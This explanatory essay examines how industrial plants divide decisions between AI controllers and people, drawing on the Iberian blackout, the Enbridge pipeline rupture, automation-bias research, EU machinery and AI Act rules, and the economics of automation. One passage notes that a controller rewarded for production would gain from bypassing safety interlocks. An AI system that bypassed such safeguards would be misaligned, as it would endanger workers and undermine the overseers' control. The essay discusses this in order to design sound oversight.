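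Sometimes a physical decision must be made faster than people can act. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power after the voltage in the Spanish grid rose too high. It was Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), an expert panel's report, describes shunt reactors, which could have helped to hold the voltage down but which operators connected by hand. When the voltage began its final rise, about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest. The power lines to France and Morocco were lost 24 seconds after the first large loss of generation. Human judgement could not help at that stage, but it could have helped earlier, when people were deciding which equipment should switch on automatically.

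### Six decisions

The table applies the five tests to six decisions in a typical plant.

| Decision | Harm if wrong | Time available | New situations | Safety against output | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming a valve | Small, soon corrected | Seconds to minutes | Rare | Settled by the limits | Control engineer |
| Rejecting a part | Usually small, serious for a brake disc | Seconds | Occasional | Slight | Quality manager |
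| Emergency trip | Severe | Seconds to minutes | Rarely matter, as the limit is fixed | Settled beforehand | Safety engineer |
| Restarting after a trip | Severe | Hours | Common | Yes | Shift supervisor |
| Bypassing an interlock | Severe | Usually hours | Common | Yes | Whoever signs the permit |
| Changing the AI's limits or goal | Severe, repeated in later decisions | Days | Common | Yes | Plant manager |

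A machine should make small, frequent adjustments such as valve trims. The cooling controller BCOOLER made 288 decisions a day, and a person who spent 30 seconds approving each one would need 2.4 hours a day. It makes more sense for a person to supervise such a controller, letting it act and stepping in when necessary. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person can correct single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people study many results and then retrain or redesign the system. For valve trims, an engineer who reviews the trends weekly will probably achieve more than an operator who glances at each adjustment.

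A machine can also reject parts, and whether a person should check its decisions depends on how many errors people catch and how many they add. A good brake disc that the machine rejects can be set aside and checked again, but a cracked one that reaches a customer's car is hard to get back. The line should therefore reject doubtful discs automatically and let an inspector examine them later, without holding up production.

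An emergency trip should be automatic because people are too slow, although the harm it prevents is among the worst in the table. Anyone in the plant should also be able to trip the equipment by hand, but nobody should have to approve an automatic trip. If there is enough time, engineers can set an alarm to sound before the trip. The operator may then fix the cause and avoid a shutdown, and if she doesn't, the trip still works. The equipment must have a safe state to go to. Bainbridge points out that some processes, such as an aircraft in flight, can't simply stop and have to be stabilised first.

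After a trip the equipment is stopped, so a delay costs money but rarely adds danger. The trip shows that something reached a limit, but the cause may be something no sensor detects, such as a cracked pipe or a tool left in a duct. A program can require a normal level and shut valves before it allows a restart, but a person should then decide whether anyone has found the cause.

Bypassing an interlock means disabling it so that the plant can keep running, usually because a sensor has failed. This maintains output but makes the plant less safe. CISA and its partner agencies list bypasses of safety processes among the risks of using AI in industrial control. A controller rewarded for production would gain from almost any bypass, and so would a supervisor with a production target. At Buncefield, people kept filling a tank whose gauge had stuck 14 times in little more than three months. The permit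 for a bypass should therefore come from someone who isn't responsible for that shift's output. It should also expire automatically and specify a substitute for the interlock, such as a worker assigned only to watch the tank level.

Changes to the AI's limits or goal deserve the most care, because one approval affects every later decision. Suppose a learned controller's records show that raising a tank's upper limit from 80 to 85 per cent would save energy. The records don't show the risk of an overflow, because the tank has never overflowed, so a person has to consider that risk.

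Reviewers who start from the AI's own analysis find it difficult to spot hazards that the AI missed. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that these engineers mostly check the hazards on the AI's list and spend too little time looking for others. They may also doubt themselves when they think of a hazard that the AI did not mention. Siddique estimates that checking the list takes 60 to 70 per cent of their effort, but this figure is a guess. Reviewers can avoid much of the problem by writing their own list before they look at the AI's.

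### The pipeline rupture at Marshall

Leaving a restart to people does not guarantee that they will decide well. On 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge burst in a wetland in Marshall, Michigan. NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the official US accident report, traces the break to corrosion and cracks. Operators ran the line from Edmonton, in western Canada, and had software that checked for leaks by comparing the oil entering the line with the oil leaving it.

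The pipe burst at 5:58 p.m. during a planned shutdown, and the software raised a leak alarm within about five minutes. A shutdown can also set off the alarm by leaving pockets of vapour in the pipeline, which the staff called column separation. The analyst responsible for the software decided that this was the cause. The alarm cleared, as such alarms do once the oil stops moving, and the staff stopped worrying about it. The operator who took over that evening said nobody had told him about the alarms.

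That operator restarted the line at 4:04 the next morning, and the leak alarms returned. Company procedure required a shutdown if column separation lasted more than ten minutes. The staff consulted a draft procedure that allowed more time and kept pumping for about an hour. By the end of that hour, oil was entering the line at about 1,500 cubic metres an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only about 270 cubic metres since the restart. The operator said that either the line had drained during the shutdown or it was leaking.

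The analyst told the shift lead that the alarm was false, and a supervisor on call advised them to try starting the line again. The second start lasted half an hour. "Something about this feels wrong," the operator said afterwards. An operator on the next shift looked back through the records and spotted the original drop in pressure. A shift lead then asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager didn't think it was necessary, partly because "we haven't had any phone calls", and agreed to a third start. At 11:17, before the third start, a worker from a gas company phoned to report oil in a creek. The control room began closing valves a minute later.

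The two restarts accounted for 81 per cent of the roughly 3,200 cubic metres of oil that escaped. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to the oil, and by 2012 the clean-up had cost more than $767 million.

The software was right, but people overruled it for 17 hours because column separation did make it unreliable and each new alarm seemed to fit the explanation they had already accepted. The operator on duty when the pipe burst was also responsible for three other lines. The NTSB blamed inadequate training and failures throughout the company, and Canada's National Energy Board also found that staff had not followed approved procedures.

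A program that enforced the ten-minute limit would have ended the first restart about 40 minutes sooner. People still had to decide whether to restart at all, but they based that decision on the same pressure readings and alarms they had already misinterpreted. They needed evidence from outside the control system, which they could have gotten by sending someone to look.

### Why people miss failures in automatic systems

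Bainbridge had explained much of the problem 27 years earlier. Designers automate a process because they think operators are unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks nobody knew how to automate. Operators also have to watch the automatic system in case it fails. Research on vigilance since 1950 had found that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

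A good controller can also hide a fault. If sludge slowly blocks the outlet of a tank, a PID controller opens the valve a little further each day and the level stays at 60 per cent. The operator sees a normal reading until the valve is fully open and the level starts to climb. Bainbridge therefore recommends that automatic systems monitor for unusual movements like these and make their failures obvious.

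Operators also lose skill when they stop controlling the process by hand. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setpoint smoothly with a few moves, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argues that after years of watching a screen, the experienced operator may have become a beginner again. Operators who controlled plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic system, just when something has gone wrong, has had no such preparation. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which later generations would not have.

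The paper is mainly an argument with few measurements, so it can't show how fast skills fade in a modern plant. But the concern has lasted. According to Digital Watch's *NSA warns AI poses new risks for operational technology*, the guidance from CISA and its partners, including the US National Security Agency, also warns that relying too much on AI may erode human skills.

Bainbridge's deepest objection is that if a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell whether a particular decision is right. Bainbridge suggests that the computer should decide by a method and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. People cannot follow how a neural network with thousands of weights reaches a decision, so the operator can judge only whether its output looks acceptable. That judgement is open to automation bias,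 because after months of acceptable output, today's will probably look acceptable too.

Asking for approval of every action makes this worse. Suppose a system recommends a valve setting every 15 minutes and is wrong once in 1,000 times. An operator on a 12-hour shift approves 48 recommendations and will see a wrong one about once every 21 shifts. After a month of pressing "accept" without consequences, few people would still investigate each one. Faas and colleagues gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Checking test marks is very different from factory work, but operators who must approve every action can also have too many approvals and too little time.

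A plant should therefore require human approval only when a decision is rare and important enough for someone to investigate it properly, and there is time to do so. Restarts, bypasses and changes to the AI's limits meet these conditions.

### Making supervision work

Bainbridge's remedy for fading skill is to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or to give them a simulator if that is impractical. Bridges and colleagues offer a formula for the benefit of practice. With other conditions good, and for someone who practises only occasionally, the chance of getting a response wrong is roughly

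0.0008 × (250 / n)^0.6

where *n* is the number of times a year that the operator practises the response or uses it in earnest. Once a year gives about 2 per cent, and once in ten years gives about 9 per cent. The slight fatigue that Bridges and colleagues consider normal in the industry doubles both figures. The operator who practises once in ten years would then fail about 17 per cent of the time, too often to count as a safeguard. The formula is a consultancy's estimate, so the exact percentages deserve little trust, but drills are cheap enough that this hardly matters. If 20 operators each practise ten responses a year at 15 minutes a time, the drills take 50 hours. Bainbridge notes that the most successful automated plants may need to spend the most on training, since their operators get so little practice from real faults.

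Alarms have to leave operators time to act, and there must not be too many of them, because an operator who would have 20 minutes to respond to a single alarm may have much less when many go off together. Before a fatal fire at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, in 2022, more than 3,700 alarms went off in 12 hours, an average of about 50 every ten minutes. IChemE's *Lead Process Safety Metrics* gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of a flood that an operator can't manage. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery's alarms overwhelmed and distracted the operators, who responded late or incorrectly to critical ones.

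Operators also need the authority to stop equipment. At Enbridge, the operator who suspected a leak deferred to the analyst and the shift leads. A plant can allow any one person to stop the equipment without justifying it, but require several people to agree to a restart. Managers have to accept some needless stops under this rule, and if they criticise people for them, people will not use the authority.

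The last remedy is to limit how many systems one person watches. Suppose each unit needs 20 minutes of attention once in an eight-hour shift, at a random moment. Someone with four units is busy for only 17 per cent of the shift, and while one unit needs attention there is a 12 per cent chance that another will too. With 12 units that chance is 37 per cent. Faults also tend to happen together, because a storm or a power dip affects every unit at once. The Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements* therefore assesses whether a control room has enough people for a hazardous incident, when the workload is heaviest. A company that cuts staff because its AI keeps the average shift quiet may have too few people for such an incident.

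### Whether to keep a person regardless

Some people would remove operators from any decision in which operators add more errors than they catch. At Siemens, inspectors who saw only a quality score made the AI's results worse, and at Enbridge, staff overruled a correct alarm. If a plant keeps people in such decisions for appearances, somebody suffers from the extra failures.

This argument is convincing where a plant has measured both kinds of error. It has no such figures for restarts and bypasses, and a good record in routine operation is weak evidence about them. Removing operators also leaves designers' errors in place. Bainbridge notes that these errors can be a major source of operating problems, and operators sometimes catch them. The decisions also affect one another. An operator who no longer trims valves will know less about the process when it has to be restarted, so the plant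 has to replace that experience with drills.

Others hold that a person must stay in charge of serious decisions however well the machine performs. Faas and colleagues say that oversight ensures accountability and preserves human judgement in decisions that affect people's lives. Bainbridge expected the public to reject some high-risk systems without a human component. On this view, people who live beside a chemical plant did not choose its risks, so they are owed someone who can explain a decision and who stands to lose something by being careless.

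The demand is reasonable, but meeting it doesn't require a person to decide at the moment of action. The engineer who chose the trip point had weeks to consider it and can answer for the trip. Assigning an operator to the vessel that bursts in 8 minutes would only provide someone to blame. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

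If an AI system eventually diagnoses the causes of trips better than supervisors do, the two views will conflict over decisions such as restarts. One side would let the AI restart the plant, while the other would still require the supervisor's signature, even if that made the decisions less accurate. A plant can avoid most of the conflict by restarting only when both the supervisor and the AI agree. This prevents the supervisor from overruling a correct warning, as the staff did at Enbridge, and prevents the AI from restarting equipment that a worker has just seen leaking. It also increases downtime, because either of them can keep the plant shut by mistake. Supervisors may check less carefully if they expect the AI to catch any problem, so they should record their own verdict before they see the AI's.

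## What law and safety standards require

The law limits companies' choices about which decisions stay with people. Technical standards are voluntary, but a company that ignored a well-known one would find that hard to defend after an accident. Official guidance is only advice. The European Union has binding rules on learned safety functions in machines, and it changed several of them in July 2026.

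Suppose a company makes presses that bend metal sheets. A worker puts each sheet in by hand, and a light curtain, a set of light beams across the opening, stops the press if a hand breaks a beam. The company wants to add a learned controller that adjusts speed and force to reduce scrap, and is considering replacing the light curtain with a camera and a neural network that recognises hands. Under EU law, replacing the light curtain has far greater consequences than adding the controller.

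### Two European laws and their dates

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, sets safety requirements for the design of machines. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027.

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers AI in general and puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. AI in a product is high-risk if certain EU safety laws require an independent body to assess the product, and the AI is either a safety component of the product or the product itself.

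These duties were due to apply to AI in products by August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, also gives 2028 as the year of full effect. The Act also lists some uses of AI that are high-risk in their own right, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The duties apply to those uses from 2 December 2027.

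The amendment also removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's detailed duties apply directly. AI in a machine can still be high-risk, but its maker's duties will come from the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to that regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Makers may therefore have to follow the Machinery Regulation without these additions for up to 18 months.

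Makers also lack technical standards to work from. Authorities presume that a machine meets the law if it follows a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the EU has officially recognised. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, notes that no such standard yet covers AI under this regulation, though the regulation's safety requirements apply in full. In the meantime, makers may use the AI Act's harmonised standards where they exist. A separate proposal in a Council of the European Union document (2026) would change the rules on common specifications, which the Commission can write when suitable standards are missing.

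### Who has to assess the press

The European Union lists hand-fed metal presses as risky machines if their moving parts can travel more than 6 millimetres and move faster than 30 millimetres a second. The maker may assess such a press itself if it follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. Otherwise the maker needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

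Replacing the light curtain with the learned camera system removes that choice. A notified body must assess any safety component "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. If the maker builds the camera system into the press, this stricter procedure applies only to that system. The regulation reserves the procedure for serious risks where, for example, standards are missing or existing ways of assessing them are uncertain.

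It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a network whose weights no longer change. Intertek (2025) thinks it does, because the unpredictability that concerns regulators comes from training and remains after learning stops, but Intertek is a testing company and stands to gain from that reading. The regulation also refers to a machine's "learning phase" and "intended evolution", terms that suit a fixed network less well than a machine that keeps changing. Using a notified body is still the safer choice, because a maker who wrongly chose self-assessment might have to withdraw the press from sale.

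Whether the controller for speed and force is a safety component depends on what harm its failure could cause. Under the European Union's July amendment, AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation, automation or quality control is not a safety component. But AI counts as one if its failure would endanger health and safety. With the light curtain in place, a badly chosen force might only ruin a sheet. If it could also shatter the tool and throw fragments at the worker, the exemption would not apply. The maker could cap the force with fixed logic and argue that the controller can no longer hurt anyone, though neither provision mentions separate safeguards.

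A factory that adds the camera system to a press it already owns may become the legal manufacturer of that press. This happens if the original maker did not plan for the change, the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the press therefore needs protective devices that require altering its safety controls. The factory must then arrange the assessment and declare, on its sole responsibility, that the press complies.

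### What a person must be able to do

The current text of Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, override it, and stop it in a safe state. The maker must also help them stay aware of automation bias. These measures must be proportionate to the risk.

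A learned controller may run in closed-loop mode under Article 14, because the article does not require anyone to approve each action of an industrial system. Only systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features need separate confirmation by two people. The article also does not require makers to show that overseers improve the results. Even with a stop button, a clear screen and good instructions, overseers could add more errors than they catch, as some inspectors did at Siemens.

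Equivalent requirements for the press are due by August 2028, but the Machinery Regulation already contains some of them. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act outside the task and space defined for it, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Where relevant, it must also show operators what it is going to do and why. Makers must also consider the principle of "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", the kind of task Bainbridge warned about.

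The table applies the EU rules to a machine such as the press, using versions of the six decisions from the previous section.

| Decision | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| Adjusting speed or force | No human approval, but the machine must stay within its defined task and space |
| Rejecting a part | No human approval, and no high-risk duties if the check has no bearing on safety |
| Stopping in an emergency | Guards or automatic protective devices, usually with an emergency stop button as a backup |
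| Restarting | A deliberate human action, unless an automatic restart would be safe |
| Running with a guard disabled | Normally a person who keeps holding a control, in conditions of reduced risk |
| Changing safety limits | Neither the machine nor its operators may do this if it could be dangerous |

The rule on safety limits restricts learned control the most. For example, a system may not let a press close while a hand is slightly nearer than the limit allows, even if it finds that doing so would speed up the work, and even while it is still learning. The rule on restarts is looser, because the maker decides in its risk assessment whether an automatic restart would be safe.

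Neither law sets a maximum number of machines per overseer or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Neither has a general rule on whether a supervisor with a production target may approve a restart. Since February 2025, companies that use AI have had to improve their staff's understanding of it, but the July amendment weakened this duty, and they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

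### The rules for a distillation column

A distillation column that runs under pressure comes under a different product law. *Annex I* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists pressure equipment as point 7, and the July amendment left it in the group to which the AI Act applies directly. A learned controller that only saves steam, like the one at Yokkaichi, would probably not be a safety component if its failure could not endanger anyone. A learned system that replaced the column's high-pressure trip would clearly be a safety component, and it would be high-risk if the column needed an independent assessment, which depends on the column's pressure, size and contents.

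Article 14 would then apply directly from 2 August 2028, as would a duty on the plant itself to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The requirements the Commission must add to machinery law cover design, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, but not this duty on the user. The AI Act would therefore require a plant with a learned pressure trip to appoint a competent overseer, but not a factory with a learned hand detector, although national safety law might require the factory to appoint one.

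Two provisions could reduce the number of systems affected by the AI Act. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equal protection, so that some of the Act's duties can be limited. Systems of a type and model on the market before the deadline are exempt unless their design changes significantly. It is less clear whether retraining a network on new data would count as such a change.

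General law on industrial accidents applies to the column whatever controls it. The EU's Seveso III Directive requires sites with large amounts of dangerous substances to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety rule requires companies to review the safety effects of a change in process technology before they make it. Both would cover installing a learned controller, but neither contains specific requirements for one.

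### What functional-safety standards ask of software

The most important voluntary standards are IEC 61508, which covers safety systems in general, and IEC 61511, which adapts it to process plants. IEC 61508 requires engineers to write down all safety requirements, design the software to meet them, test each part, and record which code and tests correspond to each requirement. Higher safety integrity levels call for stricter methods and more independent assessment. Under IEC 61511, plants typically program their trips in restricted languages such as ladder logic, which leave fewer ways to make a mistake.

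A requirement such as "close the valve when the level reaches 90" is easy to specify and test. "Stop the press when a hand enters" is much harder, because engineers can't list every glove, sleeve and shadow, and no single weight in a trained network corresponds to a requirement. The training images partly serve as the specification, and if none of them show wet gloves, nobody may notice.

Testing can't easily make up for this. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need about 30,000 tests without a miss to show that the detector misses fewer than one hand in 10,000, and retraining the network would put those results in doubt. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. That entry covers only one technique and doesn't ban machine learning, but the standard gives engineers no accepted method for justifying a learned safety function.

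ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, addresses the gap by classifying AI according to its use. Some AI performs a safety function, as the hand detector does, and some helps engineers develop one. Other AI is outside the safety function but can still affect safety, as a steam-saving controller does if it changes how often the trip has to act. AI may also be separated well enough that it can't affect safety. The report then considers whether existing standards can deal with the technology fully, only with extra measures, or not at all. These measures include a supervising function that keeps the AI's output within safe limits, much like a safety filter.

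This classification is useful because it directs the most effort to the hand detector and lets the steam-saving controller depend on a conventional trip. But the report contains only guidance, so a maker can't show that a product complies with it. ISO and IEC have since worked on a technical specification, TS 22440, that is meant to provide requirements.

### Robots, cybersecurity and official guidance

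The standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has one part for robot makers and another for companies that build robots into working cells. The 2025 edition describes safety functions in more detail than the previous one, covers robots that work beside people, and adds cybersecurity. A robot controlled by a neural network can use the same protection as a programmed one, because a conventional safety circuit can limit its speed or stop it regardless of what movement the network computes.

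Stopping is harder for a humanoid robot, which may fall if it loses power. The Machinery Regulation normally requires a machine to cut power to its motors when it stops. It allows the power to stay on if operation requires it, as long as the machine monitors that it stays still. That may suit an ordinary pause, but the maker must also design an emergency stop that creates no additional risk.

CISA and its partners have published non-binding guidance on industrial AI for owners of critical infrastructure. Its four principles are to understand AI, to consider whether the plant has a good case for using it, to set up governance and testing, and to build in oversight and failsafes. The guidance also covers practical problems that product law largely leaves to the plant. An AI system that raises false alarms can distract operators and cause needless shutdowns. Collecting plant data in one place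 for training also creates a target, because attackers could use it to plan more precise damage.

CISA and its partners warn that regulators may require hard-to-produce records of AI decisions. The EU already requires software-based safety systems in machines with self-evolving behaviour to record data about their safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. Records of safety software versions must remain available for five years, and machines must collect evidence of any change to their software.

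A forum at a Beijing conference held from 1 to 3 December 2026 covered reliability testing for industrial AI agents, according to CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026). The Internet Society of China co-hosted the event. The forum is a sign of interest in common tests, but a conference can't require factories to use them.

### Who is liable after an injury

Suppose that in 2029 the camera system fails to recognise a gloved hand and the press crushes it. The worker may have a claim against the maker under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The worker must prove that the press was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. Software counts as a product, so the company that developed the network can be liable too. If the factory substantially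 modified the press without the maker's involvement, it can be liable as the manufacturer.

An injured worker would find it difficult to prove that a neural network is defective, so a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court presumes a defect if the company refuses or if the press did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. The Commission proposed a separate directive to help people who sue over someone's fault in using AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

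National law determines what the employer owes. In Germany and most of the United States, insurance pays for workplace injuries regardless of fault, and in return workers usually can't sue their employer. Authorities can still penalise an employer for neglecting its safety duties, for example if it assigned an overseer who had no training or too little time to react.

The worker may also run out of time to get the evidence. The directive generally allows three years to bring a claim, but the press's record of its safety decisions has to be kept for only one year. The Machinery Regulation provides for this record solely so that authorities can check compliance. Unless someone secures the record soon after the accident, the factory may have deleted it by the time the case reaches court.

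## Whether industrial AI replaces workers or assists them

The law requires human involvement in only a few of a plant's decisions. The company chooses who or what makes the rest, usually based on cost. Economists broadly agree on how to analyse that choice, but they disagree about whether companies automate too much.

### How a task goes to a worker or a machine

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a list of tasks. A company gives each task either to labour or to capital, which here means machines and software. Once a machine can do a task, the company uses the machine if it costs less than a worker.

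Automating a task displaces the workers who did it, which always lowers labour's share of the value the company creates. But it also cuts costs, so the company may sell more and need more people for the tasks it hasn't automated. Companies also create new tasks that people do better than machines, such as checking a learned model for drift, and these raise labour's share again.

The total that a company pays its workers is

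wage bill = value added × labour's share

where value added is sales minus the cost of materials and services bought from others. Suppose a company has a value added of £10 million and labour's share is 60 per cent, so the wage bill is £6 million. Automation reduces the share to 50 per cent, and lower costs help value added grow to £11 million. The wage bill falls to £5.5 million, although the company is more productive. Value added would have to reach £12 million to keep the wage bill where it was. If new tasks raise labour's share to 55 per cent, though, £11 million is enough, because the wage bill is then £6.05 million.

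A mediocre machine can therefore be worse for workers than an excellent one. If it costs only slightly less than the workers it displaces, value added hardly grows and the wage bill falls to about £5 million.

Acemoglu and Restrepo used American industry data to explain why employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades. They found that automation had displaced workers faster, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks restored less work than before and productivity grew more slowly. Very few factories used learned control in those decades, so the findings concern conventional robots and other programmed machines. They show that new tasks may not make up for lost ones, but AI's effect on employment could be better or worse.

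### Adding the cost of failure

In a plant, a mistake can cost far more than the decision itself. A company that takes this into account should automate a decision when

c_AI + p_AI × L < c_H + p_H × L

Here c is the running cost per decision, p is the chance of failure and L is the loss from a failure. The labels AI and H stand for the AI system and the human.

Suppose an operator adjusts a valve every 15 minutes. Each adjustment takes a minute, which costs 50p at £30 an hour. A learned controller would cost £7,000 a year to run and maintain, or 20p for each of its roughly 35,000 decisions. The operator chooses a bad setting once in 1,000 times and the controller once in 500, and a bad setting spoils £200 of product. Including spoiled product, the operator costs an average of 50p + 20p = 70p per decision, and the controller costs 20p + 40p = 60p. The plant should automate, even though the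 controller makes twice as many mistakes.

If a bad setting spoiled £400 of product, the operator would cost 90p and the controller £1, so the plant should keep the operator. The two would cost the same if it spoiled £300.

A larger loss favours whichever is more reliable, the controller or the operator. If the controller failed only once in 2,000 times, it would be cheaper than the operator whatever the size of the loss. But the formula works badly for an explosion because the company's neighbours would bear much of the harm, so a company that counts only its own losses will choose a cheap, unreliable option too often.

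Requiring someone to supervise the controller changes the comparison. A supervisor on duty day and night costs £720 a day, or £7.50 for each of the valve's 96 daily decisions, far more than the operator's total of 70p. If the supervisor watches 50 such controllers, supervision costs 15p per decision. If supervisors also catch half of the controller's mistakes in time, the total is 55p (20p for the controller, 15p for supervision and 20p for the remaining mistakes), which is cheaper than either the operator or the unsupervised controller. With 25 controllers per supervisor, the total rises to 70p, the same as the operator's.

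The rule therefore gives the plant a reason to assign each supervisor as many controllers as possible. But if a supervisor watching 50 controllers catches none of their mistakes, the total rises to 75p, and the plant would have done better to keep the operator.

### One valve and fifteen valves

These calculations assume that the plant can use the minutes it saves. At one minute each, 96 valve adjustments take 1.6 hours a day, which is less than 7 per cent of the 24 hours that somebody has to be in the control room. The plant therefore still has to staff the control room after the controller takes over every decision about the valve.

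If a plant employs as many people as before, it saves no wages. Its only labour gain is whatever the operators do with the extra time, so the controller has to pay for itself in other ways. At ENEOS Materials, where operators used to adjust two valves themselves, the reported gain was lower steam use.

The effect on jobs can change when a plant automates many such decisions. Suppose three operators work in the control room on every shift, for a total of 72 hours of work a day. Automating 15 valves frees 24 of those hours, which is equivalent to one of the three posts. Staffing a post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five people once the plant allows for holidays and sickness. The plant might therefore keep all its operators until it automates the fifteenth valve, and then cut about five jobs.

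In a real plant, the operators' free minutes are scattered across the shift and an emergency may need all three operators at once, which makes it harder to cut a post. But if the company moves several plants into a shared control room, where operators can help one another, it may be able to cut the post. The number of jobs then depends more on how many operators an emergency requires than on how well the AI sets valves.

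A company can cut jobs without dismissing anyone. If two of a plant's operators retire each year and the company doesn't replace them, five jobs disappear in two and a half years. The remaining operators may truthfully say that the AI only helped them, because the people who lost out are those the plant would have hired. But if a plant can't find anyone to replace its retiring operators, the same AI controller may keep it open without displacing anyone.

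### Whether companies automate too much

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb gave one reason for optimism in earlier work, arguing that cheaper prediction makes some kinds of judgement more valuable. For example, if learned models raise the number of warnings about failing pumps from five a month to fifty, someone has to decide which ones justify stopping production, and a planner who does this well becomes more useful. But if managers have already set a cost for an hour's stoppage, software can sort the warnings, and the extra value may go to the few people who set costs and limits rather than to operators.

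In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that technologists, executives and policymakers have too much incentive to automate work and too little to augment it. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, which Brynjolfsson thinks has encouraged researchers to build machines that imitate people. When AI augments workers, he says, they keep the power to insist on a share of the value they help create. He also expects augmentation to produce far more value than automation, because it leads to new products and abilities. *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) reports a similar warning from Acemoglu that AI threatens job security unless researchers choose more varied paths.

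A tax on employment could lead a company to automate too much even if it calculates its own costs correctly. Suppose 15p of the operator's 50p is employment tax, and the controller carries no such tax. The company pays the tax, but the tax uses up no labour or materials, because the government can spend the money on something else. Without the tax, the operator costs 55p per decision, including mistakes, and the controller costs 60p. With the tax, the operator costs the company 70p, so it automates, and society pays 5p more per decision for the same work.

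Agrawal and colleagues reply that the aim of AI research is a poor guide to its effect on workers. An AI system designed to automate one task can often help people with other tasks, or with their whole job. An article from Rotman, the University of Toronto's business school, summarizes the point as "One worker's automation is another's augmentation." If AI takes over a rare and valuable skill, many more people can do the work that used to require it, which may raise their pay and reduce inequality. AI that helps only people who already have rare skills can make inequality worse.

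Suppose a cement company has five experts who can judge a kiln by its flame, and nobody else may run one. If a camera and a learned model make that judgement, 50 less experienced operators could run a kiln. This replaces the experts and gives the others an opportunity. But if the company still has only five kilns, the number of jobs stays the same and pay may fall. The less experienced operators gain as a group only if cheaper cement leads to more kilns, or if they earn more running kilns than they did in their previous jobs.

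The reply argues persuasively that a company that sets out to "augment" its staff can still put some of them out of work. It doesn't answer the points about taxes and harm to neighbours, both of which can distort a company's choice whatever the AI's designers intended.

Companies that sell industrial AI usually promise that it will assist workers. *How AI Will Augment, Not Replace, Workers* (Montague), an article in Rockwell Automation's own magazine, quotes a speech in which Cyril Perducat, then the company's technology chief, said "we're not talking about removing people from the equation". In the same speech he said Rockwell wanted to use AI for closed-loop optimisation of complete production lines, which would take many decisions away from operators. He also said that language models meant "rookies" would not need to learn as much about which data to use. That would help beginners, as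 Agrawal and colleagues predict, and give experienced operators less of an advantage.

Vendors have an obvious interest in assuring the people who will work with their products that AI will assist them rather than replace them. The promise may still be true. Montague points to millions of unfilled jobs, and a plant that can't hire may well use AI only to fill gaps. But the buyer decides what to do with the hours saved, so a vendor can't guarantee that AI won't replace workers.

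### How many factories use AI

In early May 2026, 19.8 per cent of American companies used AI, as did 37 per cent of those with at least 250 employees, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Manufacturing is further behind, particularly in production itself. Until autumn 2025, the Census Bureau asked companies whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it began asking about use in any business function. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that this change raised the share of manufacturers reporting AI use by 7.5 percentage points, or 159 per cent, which implies a rise from just under 5 per cent to about 12. Most manufacturers that use AI therefore seem to use it for tasks such as marketing and paperwork.

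Surveys of workers give much higher figures. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that 47.7 per cent of manufacturing workers used generative AI for work in the second quarter of 2026, up from 35 per cent a year earlier. This includes workers such as an accountant at a car company who drafts emails with a chatbot. Large companies also count for more in surveys of workers than in surveys of companies. According to Allen, companies with at least 250 employees are 0.9 per cent of American firms but have 56 per cent of the jobs.

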